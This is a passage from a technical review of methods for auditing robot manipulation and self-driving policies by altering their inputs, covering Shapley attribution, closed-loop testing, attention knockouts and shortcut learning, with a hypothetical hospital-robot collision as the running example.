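where N is the full set of sensors. Suppose the engineers reconstruct the encounter with the nurse in a simulator. The robot stops in 90% of replays with both camera and lidar, in 80% with either one alone, and in 0% with neither. (A well-designed robot would stop if it lost both sensors, but this invented one drives on.) Leave-one-out gives each sensor 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. An engineer who saw only those scores might conclude that neither sensor mattered much and look for some third cause of the stop, when the robot never stopped without them.

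Shapley values, which come from a method for sharing the winnings of a game among players who cooperated, avoid this mistake. Imagine restoring the sensors one at a time in random order, and crediting each with the improvement at the moment of its return. A sensor's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of sensors that excludes i, and n is the number of sensors. With two sensors there are only two orders. If the camera returns before the lidar, it raises the stopping rate from 0 to 0.8, and if it returns after the lidar, from 0.8 to 0.9. Its value is therefore

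φ = ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45

and the lidar's is the same. The two values add up to 0.9, the whole difference between a robot with both sensors and a robot with neither, whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to 0.2.

Equal credit still doesn't reveal how the two sensors work together. The interaction term does, by comparing their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

I = v({camera, lidar}) − v({camera}) − v({lidar}) + v(∅) = 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.7

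A large negative value indicates redundancy, meaning that either sensor can mostly replace the other. The table compares this robot with two other invented robots that have identical Shapley values.

| Robot | Stops with one sensor | Stops with both | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant sensors | 80% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.7 |
| Independent sensors | 45% | 90% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
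| Complementary sensors | 0% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.9 |

A dirty lens would hardly affect the robot with redundant sensors, but it would halve the stopping rate of the robot with independent sensors, and the robot with complementary sensors would not stop for anyone. A hospital that received only the Shapley values could not tell which of these robots it had bought. It would also need the interaction term, or it could use the four stopping rates instead, which are easy to report when there are only two sensors.

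Measuring small effects also takes many replays. With 100 replays of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around a leave-one-out score of 0.1 would run from about 0 to 0.2.

The same reasoning complicates the explanation of the patient's collision. If the camera alone was usually enough for the robot to stop for the nurse, sparse lidar returns can't fully explain why it failed to stop for the patient, because the camera must also have failed to detect her. Suppose the engineers replay her encounter and the robot stops in 5% of runs. When they replace her lidar returns with those of a solid figure in the same place, it stops in 80%. It also stops in 80% when they restore her original lidar data and replace her camera image with one of a person standing upright without a frame. An engineer who tested only the lidar would name it as the cause, and one who tested only the camera would name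 the camera. Correcting either input would have prevented most such collisions, but neither engineer would have found that the robot had failed to detect her with either sensor.

How much real sensors overlap depends on the object and its position. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) found that a traffic cone was nearly six times as likely as a truck to be visible only to the camera (16.8% against 2.9%), whatever the distance. They calculated Shapley attributions separately for each distance zone because an overall average hid the pattern. Objects behind the vehicle depended more on lidar than those in front. So the engineers can't assume that a finding about the nurse applies to a thin metal frame, or even to the same nurse approaching from the other direction.

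When inputs are redundant, an auditor can also make them conflict instead of removing one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) did this by giving robots an instruction for a different task in the same scene. In the hospital, the engineers could place the person on the left in the camera image and on the right in the lidar data, then see which way the robot swerves.

### Letting the robot act on the altered input

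These replays have to let the robot act, because the recorded images show the corridor only as it looked to a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second. Once the altered robot slows or turns, the recording no longer matches what its camera would see. An open-loop test doesn't account for this mismatch. It measures only how the policy's next action would differ at each recorded moment, which is how Zhang and colleagues calculate their scores. In a closed-loop test, the robot carries out its actions, and they change what its camera sees next.

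An open-loop test, which compares a policy's predictions with recorded demonstrations, can lead an auditor to conclude that an input doesn't matter even when the robot needs it to act. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy without readings of the arm's own state matched the demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy did, with 0.93 to 1.03 times the error. When the policy controlled a simulated arm, removing those readings cut success to 18.2% on one group of tasks and to 2.0% on a group of long ones. The open-loop test missed this because each prediction starts from a position that the demonstrator had reached, so the policy never has to recover from its own errors.

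Removing an input from a trained policy shows what that policy came to rely on, but another policy might manage without it. Zhao and colleagues trained robot-arm policies without proprioception, and these did nearly as well as policies trained with it.

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, September 2026) combines closed-loop tests with Shapley values. It audits OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that outputs eight actions per query, on 30 simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The policy has four inputs: a camera facing the table, a camera on the arm's wrist, proprioception and the written instruction.

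For each task, Kim and Park took one successful run and located the moments when the arm's movements changed most sharply, for example from reaching to lifting. They shifted each moment to the nearest query, because the policy reads its inputs only then. This divided each run into three to six phases. The audit works with blocks, where a block is one input during one phase, such as the wrist camera during the second phase. A typical task with five phases has 20 blocks.

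They then put the arm back in its starting position and ran the task again with some of the blocks replaced. At every query, the simulator produced new images of the current scene. If an altered image made the arm miss a bowl, the next image showed the bowl still on the table, and the policy could try again. The value v(S) was the share of runs in which the arm completed the task, and the Shapley formula used these values to calculate each block's contribution. Twenty blocks allow 1,048,576 combinations, so Kim and Park sampled 128 random orders, which took 2,688 runs. In small artificial games where they could calculate the exact values, the average error from sampling stayed below 0.03.

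In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once from one phase to the next. Where the instruction determined the goal, language contributed most at the start, and the wrist camera and proprioception became more important later. A single figure for the camera's importance over a whole task would have hidden these changes. Inputs sometimes tied for first place, and in 55 of the 92 changes at least one of the top inputs stayed on top.

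To check the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the one to five blocks that each method ranked highest and measured how much the robot's success fell. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| How the method ranks blocks | Loss after replacing the top blocks | Success with only the top blocks intact |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop Shapley values | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Closed-loop leave-one-out | 0.780 | 0.017 |
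| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The gap between 0.810 and 0.670 is the main evidence for closed-loop attribution, and its confidence interval excludes zero. The comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, because Kim and Park calculated them with the same replacement values that they then used to score every method by task success. Shapley values had no clear advantage over leave-one-out when the robot lost the top-ranked blocks. They did better when the robot had only those blocks, but no method identified a handful of blocks that was usually enough for the task. Most of the improvement in the first column therefore seems to come from letting the robot act, and less from testing every combination of blocks.

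The combinations do reveal redundancy across time. For 1,046 pairs of blocks with a negative interaction, Kim and Park report that the later block added 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier one was intact and 0.082 when it was not, a 3.3-fold increase. An increase was inevitable, because a negative interaction means that the later block helps more when the earlier one is missing. They ran a better test on 38 strongly redundant pairs, using fresh runs. The average interaction was still negative, at −0.066, though individual pairs were less consistent.

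They also distinguish a robot that returns to its original path from one that completes the task on a different path. Among the redundant pairs they could test, the later input let the robot complete the task without returning to its original path in 62.5% of cases. An auditor of the hospital robot should therefore not count every departure from the recorded route as a failure, because the robot may pass the patient safely on a new path.

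### Replacement values

Kim and Park repeated the analysis with four kinds of replacement for the camera images: the average image, plain grey, a heavy blur and random noise. The rank correlations between the resulting attributions ranged from 0.734 to 0.816, and 86% to 93% of the top three blocks were the same. This agreement is enough for an engineer to decide where to look first. Kim and Park advise relying on the ranking, not the absolute values.

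The measured effect of an input can depend heavily on what replaces it. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) covered the gripper in π0.5's input images. Painting it in the background colour lowered the success rate by 52.9 percentage points on average over four groups of LIBERO tasks, while painting it black lowered the rate by 6.7. A black shape still shows where the gripper is, so the policy may have needed the gripper's position and hardly used its appearance. It would therefore be misleading to report that the gripper contributed 53 points without stating the colour used to cover it.

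Kim and Park tested one policy, only in simulation, and based each analysis on a single successful run. They also define phases by elapsed time. If a replaced image delays the arm by two seconds, the arm may still be reaching when the "lifting" phase begins, and the audit will then replace the inputs for the wrong part of the job.

Investigating a collision is also difficult because the run failed, and Kim and Park leave failed runs to future work. The hospital's engineers could use the nurse's encounter as the successful reference and swap in the patient's data one block at a time, until the robot no longer stops. They would also have to simulate the patient, because recorded footage can't show how she would have reacted if the robot had behaved differently. For example, she might have stepped back if she had seen it turning.

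### Cutting connections inside the network

Replacing an input changes everything the network computes from it. To find out where the network uses the input, an auditor can leave the inputs alone and cut connections inside. Shi and colleagues do this with attention knockouts. In a VLA, each image patch, each piece of text and each action occupies a position in the network, and attention determines how much information each position takes from the others:

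Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) · V

The network compares the arrays Q and K to score how relevant each position is to every other. V holds the information to be passed on, and d is a scaling constant. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The auditor adds M, which is 0 where a connection should remain and −∞ where it should be cut, because softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of zero.

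Shi and colleagues separate two stages. In the first, the network processes the image and the instruction, and information can pass between them. In the second, it uses both to compute the actions. They tested π0.5 and OpenVLA, the model OpenVLA-OFT is based on, with 200 simulated attempts at each of the four groups of tasks.

| Connections cut while computing actions | π0.5 success | OpenVLA success |
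|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| To the image | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| To all text | 83.1% | 0.0% |

They conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on a route from vision to action, while OpenVLA depends on both the image and the text. The difference is far too large to be chance, so an audit of one VLA may not apply to another. π0.5 may still depend on the instruction despite the result in the bottom row, because the image positions may already have absorbed the relevant information from the text by the time the model computes an action. When Shi and colleagues blocked that exchange during the reading stage, the average success of π0.5 fell to 40.0%. It fell to 11.5% on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene stays the same and only the instruction identifies the goal.

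"Text" also includes more than the instruction. On the long tasks, cutting access to the instruction's words while π0.5 computed its actions lowered success from 93.5% to 86.0%. Cutting access to two formatting marks, a line break and the mark that opens the text, lowered it to 57.5%. One possible reason is that the network stores general information at those positions. For OpenVLA, the test removed both the instruction and the fixed wording around it, so the zero in the table does not show which of the two the network needed.

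A knockout can make a policy fail even when the policy can succeed without the severed connection. When Shi and colleagues blocked the exchange between image and text in π0.5, its success on the long tasks fell to 0%, but when they also cut the text off from the actions, success rose to 71.5%. The initial failure probably came from text that had not mixed with the image and that disrupted the calculation of the actions. If a cut stops the hospital's robot from braking, the engineers should therefore make further cuts before they conclude that the severed connection carried the signal to brake.

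Shi and colleagues say their knockouts test what a policy needs under one particular intervention, and they warn against equating the resulting failures with those that occur naturally. To test whether a connection is sufficient, an auditor would instead copy the internal signals from the nurse's encounter into the patient's and check whether the robot brakes. Shi and colleagues leave that kind of test to future work.

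Knockouts can also narrow down where a fault is. On the long tasks, cutting π0.5 off from the image at its most vulnerable layer reduced success to 4%, whereas OpenVLA had vulnerable regions spread over many layers. An engineer repairing π0.5 could therefore start with that one layer.

This kind of audit requires the network's weights, as do gradient methods. A hospital that has only the robot can still run a crude leave-one-out test by covering the lidar and pushing a dummy out of the doorway. But covering the lidar replaces its reading with another one. The lidar may detect the cover as an obstacle a few millimetres away, and the robot may stop because of it.

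## What audits have found in manipulation robots and automated vehicles

Auditors who alter the inputs of trained policies have often found a robot relying on something other than what its task called for. This concern dates back to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. Most robot policies learn by imitation. Engineers record a person doing a task and train a network to output what the person did. In *CADET*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) credit de Haan and colleagues with showing that such a policy can rely on an effect of the person's action instead of the action's cause. Their example is a light that indicates braking.

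An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver sees a pedestrian and brakes for three seconds, and the camera records ten frames a second. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on gets only those two frames wrong, so over a minute of driving with one such stop, it matches the driver in 598 of 600 frames. On the road it would never brake, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

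This is causal confusion. The light is a shortcut, an input pattern that predicted the right action in training without being the reason for it. Extra information can therefore make a policy worse, since a policy that couldn't see the dashboard would have had to learn to respond to the pedestrian. An open-loop test would miss the problem, because a human driver has already turned the light on in the recorded frames.

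### The instruction and the scene

A robot arm that picks up the ketchup when told to may be following the instruction, or it may be repeating what people always did at that table in its training recordings. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested which explanation was right by changing one word of the instruction. They used ten simulated scenes from the LIBERO benchmark, each with six objects and a basket, and asked for a different object ("pick up the milk and place it in the basket") while keeping everything else the same. The new object was always visible, within reach and present in the training recordings.

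The tests covered two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act in it. The VLAs were also run on real robots in six scenes.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the requested object | Completed the task with it | Went for the original object | Completed the task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
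| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The same four policies succeed in at least 98% of attempts on the simulated tasks when given the original instructions, so an ordinary benchmark score does not reveal this problem. When they failed, the arms usually still delivered an object to the basket, but it was the wrong one.

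Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, had found the same failure earlier in the year with LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 new but feasible tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. On average across its four task groups, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of attempts and completed the old training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 60.9%.

Both studies included tasks that swap one object for another. In these tasks, π0.5 touched the requested object in 11.4% of Fang and colleagues' attempts, close to the 13.0% in the table. Both teams used publicly available versions of the model and may have tested the same network, so the agreement is stronger evidence that the measurement is repeatable than that robots in general behave this way. The failure rate also varies with the task. When the requested object had previously been part of the background,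 π0.5 touched it in 39.3% of attempts, and an older model, π0, did so in 70.9%.

Fang and colleagues then repeated these background-object tasks with the original object removed from the scene. On average, three policies touched the requested object in 64.4% of attempts, up from 39.0%, and succeeded in 40.0%, up from 20.0%. The original object had evidently been drawing the arm away. Some of the remaining 60% of attempts probably failed simply because nobody had shown the robot how to pick up that object in that place.

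### A word that reaches the network but does not steer the arm

Language affected what the arms did, although it rarely determined which object they chose. To test whether the policies had stopped using language, Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as "Please inspect the rusty umbrella carefully". The rate at which π0.5 delivered the original object fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, and LingBot-VA's fell from 99.6% to 49.2%.

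They also checked whether the network still encoded the name of the new object. For each of 60 combinations of scene and requested object, they averaged the network's activations at the positions of the instruction's words, then fitted a linear classifier to predict the requested object from those averages. The classifier was almost always right on combinations it had not seen, for both π0.5 and GR00T.

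That is weaker evidence than it sounds. The classifier read the positions where the word "milk" entered the network, so its success shows that the network had not lost the word, but the information may never have reached the part that computes the movements. Jiang and colleagues add that, on a measure based on attention, the instruction accounted for only 9.7% of what fed into π0.5's actions on the real robot, and 13.5% for GR00T. In one example, the positions for "BBQ sauce" still drew mostly on the part of the image that showed the tomato sauce. They say that none of this establishes a causal mechanism.

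A repair that Fang and colleagues tried comes closer to a causal test, because it changes what the arm does. They computed two actions from the same image, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerated the difference:

a = a₀ + ω (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it, and ω sets how strongly the instruction counts. At ω = 1 the formula returns the ordinary action, and above 1 it moves the action further in the direction the instruction had already shifted it. When a₀ came from a separate policy trained without language, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of attempts, up from 30.8%, and completed the task in 21.7%, up from 13.2%. So in π0.5 the instruction moves the arm towards the right object, but too weakly. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, which suggests that in that network the instruction had little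 effect to amplify.

If a hospital robot went to the wrong ward, its log would show the correct instruction, and a probe of its network would probably find the correct ward too. An investigator could not conclude from either that the instruction had determined where the robot went.

### A gripper that closed on nothing

Proprioception can override both the instruction and the camera. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied "false completion", in which a robot behaves as if it had finished although the camera shows that it has not.

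In one audit, a real robot running π0 had to pick up a cup and put it down somewhere else. To make the arm's own readings conflict with the camera image, the researchers made the gripper close too early, near the cup but not around it. The readings then matched a successful grasp, while the camera showed the cup still standing on the table. The researchers ran this test 50 times with the readings intact and 50 times with the readings set to zero.

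| Proprioception | Carried on to the goal | Went back to the cup | Success on the normal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 70% |
| Set to zero | 17 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 40% |

The difference between 46 and 17 is far too large to be chance. It is also hard to explain by general disruption, which would not send the arm back to the cup two times out of three. But a row of zeros is still a reading, and if it happened to resemble the arm's state at the start of the task, the policy might have returned to the cup for that reason rather than because it had begun to rely on the camera.

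The fall to 40% in the last column shows only how much π0 had come to depend on proprioception, because the policy had been trained with it. Li and colleagues conclude from the fall that proprioception carries information that vision cannot replace, but the policies that Zhao and colleagues trained without proprioception did nearly as well as those trained with it.

Their remedy keeps the readings and strengthens the visual input. A separate vision-language model describes the task's progress from the current image ("cream cheese is not grasped") and passes that description to the policy as an array of numbers that adjusts its visual features. On eight simulated tasks with dropped, swapped or relocated objects, they report a 26% gain over π0.

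The gripper's closed position, like the brake light, is an effect of the previous action. In a recording of a successful grasp, it also predicts the robot's next action almost perfectly.

### Cars that carry on as they were

A car's own motion is a similar cue. Most cars move over the next three seconds roughly as they did over the last three, so a planner that extends the current speed and direction will usually predict a path close to the recorded one. Guo and colleagues report that *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) showed that removing the perception input barely changes a planner's scores on the standard open-loop test.

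He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, checked whether this still holds for a VLA. The model, Impromptu-VLA, receives one front-camera image and text describing the car's current motion and its movement over the last three seconds. The researchers degraded or removed the image, then tested the model in two ways. In an open-loop test, they measured how far the planned path was from a human's. In a closed-loop simulator, they scored how safely the car drove, with higher scores being better.

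| Image the model received | Average distance from the human's path | Safety score | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| None | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| Shrunk by 90% and enlarged again | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |

In the open-loop test, removing the image moved the planned path about two centimetres further from the human's. But in one simulated scenario with a stationary vehicle ahead, the model slowed down when it had the image and drove on when it didn't. An engineer who had only the open-loop test could conclude that the car hardly needs its camera.

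These numbers don't support a precise estimate of how much the camera matters. The car collided in about three quarters of scenarios even with a perfect image, which left little room for a worse image to reduce safety. Cutting the encoded image into blocks and shuffling them even raised the score to 1.680, which He and colleagues attribute to more cautious driving. The bottom row is the most informative because it shows that a heavily degraded image did more harm than no image, which could not have happened if the model ignored the image.

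The finding suggests another possible cause in the hospital case. The robot's wheel sensors measured 0.8 metres per second, and in the training recordings a robot moving at that speed nearly always kept the same speed a moment later. The policy may have maintained the robot's speed largely because the robot was already moving that fast. The engineers could test this by giving the policy a lower wheel reading and leaving the camera and lidar data unchanged.

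### Other road users that ought not to matter

Guo and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for things that influence a planner although they shouldn't. They audited SparseDrive, a planner that detects other road users from six cameras and then computes a path. For each detected road user, they set its entry in the network to zero and measured how far the path moved. They then scored whether that road user could physically affect the car at all. In slightly simplified notation:

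ρ = c · max(p, u) · w

where c is the detector's confidence, p is how far the road user overlaps the car's lane now or in the next moments, u is how soon the two could collide, and w gives extra weight to vulnerable people such as pedestrians. A road user with a large effect on the path and a ρ near zero counts as a shortcut. This outside standard matters because the data alone can't supply one. If drivers in every recording slowed down near a certain kind of mailbox, no amount of statistics on those recordings would show that the mailbox was not the reason.

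Over 81 frames, relevant road users, meaning those that could matter, moved SparseDrive's path by an average of 0.046 on a relative scale, while irrelevant ones moved it by 0.005. SparseDrive therefore depended mostly on relevant road users. Guo and colleagues also report that the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame moved the path by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant one. That comparison is uneven because each frame had about 50 detected road users, and the largest of many values will usually exceed an average. The fair comparison is with the most influential relevant road user in the same frame.

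They then hid the flagged road users from the planner and say this removed the shortcuts without changing accuracy. But their measure of stability rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, and the average distance from the human's path grew from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Some of what they removed may have been useful. A van parked outside the lane scores close to zero on ρ, but a careful driver slows down beside it in case a child runs out. The method did much better on simulated planners with planted shortcuts, where 95% of the objects it flagged were real shortcuts, but the team had designed both the shortcuts and the test for them.

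### Erasing objects from the camera image

Setting an entry to zero inside a network is an artificial change. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, changed the photograph instead, with a method they call Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. Software finds each object in a front-camera image and traces its outline, and an image generator paints it out and fills the gap with plausible background. The driving model Alpamayo 1 then plans a path for the original picture and for each edited one. The model samples several paths each time, and the score for an object is the average distance between the two mean paths:

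AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄′ₜ − p̄ₜ‖

Here p̄ₜ and p̄′ₜ are the mean planned positions at step t for the original and edited images, and T is the number of steps.

The test covered about 3,000 objects erased from 210 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. On average, erasing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Among the lights whose colour the software could identify, erasing a red one moved the path by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23. These results are roughly what one would hope for, especially the effect of the traffic lights, which are small in the picture.

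Other results are odd. The 17 fire hydrants averaged 0.54 metres, more than people did. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

Such a case may be a weak basis for an explanation, because many rankings changed when the team ran the audit three times with different random seeds. Only 39.7% of the objects that ranked in a scene's top three stayed there, and only 5.7% of all objects kept their exact rank. The tennis racket's rank may be partly due to chance. Panda and colleagues conclude that the patterns by type of object are reliable but the rankings of individual objects are not. This limits the audit's use in accident investigation, because an investigator wants to know whether the car responded to a particular pedestrian, and the average over 604 people can't show that.

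The researchers give redundancy as one likely reason for the instability. A person on a crossing and two red lights are all reasons to stop, so erasing any one of them changes little, which makes leave-one-out scores misleading. The test setup may also have contributed, because the researchers gave Alpamayo 1 a single still image and blacked out the other cameras, unlike the conditions it would drive in. Larger objects also leave larger patches for the image generator to fill in, so part of the effect of buses and trucks may come from the editing.

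Panda and colleagues also report that erasing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human's in 49.3% of cases, and take this as a sign that the model isn't simply tracking the most safety-critical road user. But the figure would also be close to half if erasing objects shifted the path in random directions.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* describes a more targeted version of this test. It erases only the object identified as key in the model's stated reasoning, tracking it so that it can be removed from successive frames. For example, if the stated reason for slowing is a cyclist, the test erases the cyclist. The erased object therefore differs from model to model, even in the same scene. The paper also reports that most samples in DriveLM, a widely used driving dataset, have no single removable object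 of this kind, a further sign that one-object explanations of driving are often too simple.

### How people's recordings produced the shortcuts

Fang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues trace the failures with instructions largely to the way people collect robot data. In a given scene, the people making the recordings usually demonstrate only one task or a handful. Fang and colleagues describe the consequence with a standard rule of probability:

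P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The probability a policy gives an action, based on an image and an instruction, depends on how common the action is in such scenes and how well the instruction fits it. If the person took the soup in 98 of 100 recordings at a certain table and the milk in the other two, the policy favours the soup 49 to 1 before it receives an instruction, and the word "milk" has to outweigh those odds. If all 100 recordings show the person taking the soup, the instruction doesn't help predict the action at that table, and a policy that ignores it fits the recordings perfectly.

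LIBERO contains a useful comparison. In LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the goal, people demonstrated ten different tasks in a single scene. There π0.5 succeeds in 98.0% of attempts. Jiang and colleagues used one trained network per model for all the LIBERO tasks. The network that did what it was told in the scene with ten tasks is therefore the same one that fetched the wrong object in the scenes with one. What differed was what people had recorded there. (It may only have memorised ten pairs of sentence and movement, since nobody tested it on an eleventh.)

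When Fang and colleagues left out the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98.2% of the tasks in which each scene has its own object, compared with 98.4% when given the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, its success rate fell to 10.0%, which is what a robot would score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time.

Jiang and colleagues found that, before π0.5's final training on LIBERO, its activations for the instruction grouped mainly by the object the instruction named. After that training, activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene.

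Data collection is only part of the cause. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.1% of attempts across all four groups of LIBERO tasks and π0 in only 18.5%, although both had trained on LIBERO recordings. The network's design or earlier training must also matter. Fang and colleagues mention one possible cause in the design, where an instruction takes up a few dozen positions in the network while the images take up hundreds or thousands.

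The other shortcuts probably arose in a similar way, though there is less evidence for this. People who demonstrate a grasp usually succeed, and a team that wants clean data has reason to discard the failures, so the recordings may contain hardly any examples of a closed gripper without a cup in it. Driving data mostly shows cars continuing their current motion. Engineers can counteract this when they train the planner. Guo and colleagues mention two planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, whose developers hid the car's own motion or the vehicle in front during part of the training so that the planner could not rely on them. The open-loop test made the problem worse, because a team that picks its planner by that score has little reason to check whether the planner uses the camera.

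A technical finding such as "the arm's choice depended on the scene and not on the instruction" can be traced to human decisions. Somebody decided to record one task per table, presumably because repeating a task is quicker than setting up a new one, and somebody accepted a benchmark score that could not expose the result. An engineer can treat the symptom by amplifying the instruction, as Fang and colleagues did, but π0.5 still failed in almost four out of five attempts. Changing the recordings should do more. To test this, a team could record a second task in half of its scenes, chosen at random, retrain the policy, and then ask in every scene for an object that nobody had demonstrated there. If the robot follows the instruction more often in the scenes with two tasks, the way people collected the data was part of the cause.

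## How far an audit's finding can be trusted

The auditors who found these shortcuts did so by altering a robot's inputs, so their findings depend on the alterations they chose. An engineer's conclusion that sparse lidar returns caused the hospital collision likewise depends on the choice of replacement data, measure and number of replays. A manufacturer who dislikes the result will question each choice.

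### Black images and frozen images

A common criticism is that the result depends on what replaces the missing input. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of losing a camera in simulated LIBERO tasks: a blackout, where the policy receives an all-black image, and a freeze, where it keeps receiving the image from the moment the fault began. Each row of the table covers 150 attempts by π0.5 with the wrist camera lost from the start.

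| Wrist camera | Success | Steps in contact with other objects | Attempts that displaced another object | Attempts with sustained force above 100 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 95.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Black | 21.3% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Frozen | 0.0% | 19.5% | 42.7% | 36.0% |

An auditor who used black images would report that losing the camera makes the robot fail but hardly makes it more dangerous, while one who used frozen images would report that the robot pushes into things.

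Both would be right, because they tested different faults. A black image carries no information, so the policy has to rely on its other inputs. A version trained without proprioception never succeeded with a black wrist image. A frozen image carries outdated information that looks valid. For the first 20 steps after the freeze, the arm moved in almost the same direction as it would have with a working camera. Between steps 50 and 79, the two directions were almost unrelated. An open-loop test on the first few images would have shown that freezing the camera had no effect.

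Wrong information can also do more harm than missing information. The policy in *ResCue* (2026) receives a mask that marks the object to pick up. Blanking the mask lowered the policy's success rate from 56.5% to 46.9%, and marking the wrong object lowered it to 24.6%.

Auditors should choose the replacement to fit the question. A black image can show what happens when something covers the lens, and a frozen one what happens when the data link stalls. To explain why the robot stopped for the nurse and not for the patient, engineers should swap in the nurse's data. Kim and Park tried four replacements and found that the choice affected rankings less than the size of each effect.

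Suh and colleagues repeated the test on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. The arm succeeded in all ten trials with both cameras working and in none with the wrist camera black or frozen. These results confirm that the policy needed its wrist camera, but they can't confirm that the two faults differ in effect, because a robot with a true success rate of 21.3% would still fail ten trials in a row about one time in eleven. When the fault was in the other camera, which views the whole scene, the arm succeeded nine times with a black image and five times with a frozen one. That matches the simulation, but a gap this large could easily be due to chance. Each policy also came from a single training run, and another run might give different numbers.

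### Inputs unlike anything in training

A policy trained on ordinary images has never received an all-black image or one with a blurred square over a patient's legs. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object that such edits are not "naturalistic" and that the network's response to them may not be well defined. The robot may fail because the altered image is unfamiliar rather than because it needed the information the auditor removed.

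Suh and colleagues' results suggest that this effect can be large. When they blacked out the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 22.7% of attempts. Success rose to 64.7% when they replaced the network's encoding of the black image with the average encoding of that camera's training images, which contains no more information about the current scene. If the policy succeeds in about 95% of attempts with both cameras working, more than half of the loss came from how it handled a black image. An auditor who attributed the whole loss to the missing view would have greatly overstated how much the policy needs that view.

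Retraining can accustom a policy to a missing input. Suh and colleagues blacked out the camera image in 20% of training samples, and the retrained policy succeeded in 94.7% of attempts with the scene camera black. But this policy differs from the original and gave more attention to the other camera. Its success shows what a robot can learn to do without the scene camera, but an accident investigator needs to know about the policy that was running during the accident.

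Auditors can also make the edit look natural. Suh and colleagues hid the objects from the simulated wrist camera, although the arm could still touch them. In a control run using the same rendering software with the objects visible, the policy succeeded in 95.3% of attempts. With the objects hidden, it succeeded in only 2.7%, compared with 21.3% when the whole wrist image was black. Hiding only the objects presumably did more harm because the resulting image was still believable, unlike a black one. A natural-looking edit therefore avoids the problem of unrealistic images, but it gives the policy false information.

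This criticism is weaker when the accident involved unfamiliar inputs. If the hospital robot's training recordings showed few people with walking frames, the patient was also unlike the training data, and the hospital needs to know how the policy behaves in such cases. The criticism matters most for claims about how a policy uses an input in normal operation.

### Maps that do not depend on the model

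A saliency map is an image that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise wrong answers. A map that explains the network's decisions should change in both cases.

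Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last image-processing layer, both passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same under random weights. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. An engineer who used guided backpropagation on the hospital robot might see the patient outlined and conclude that the policy had recognised her, even though an untrained network would have produced the same outline.

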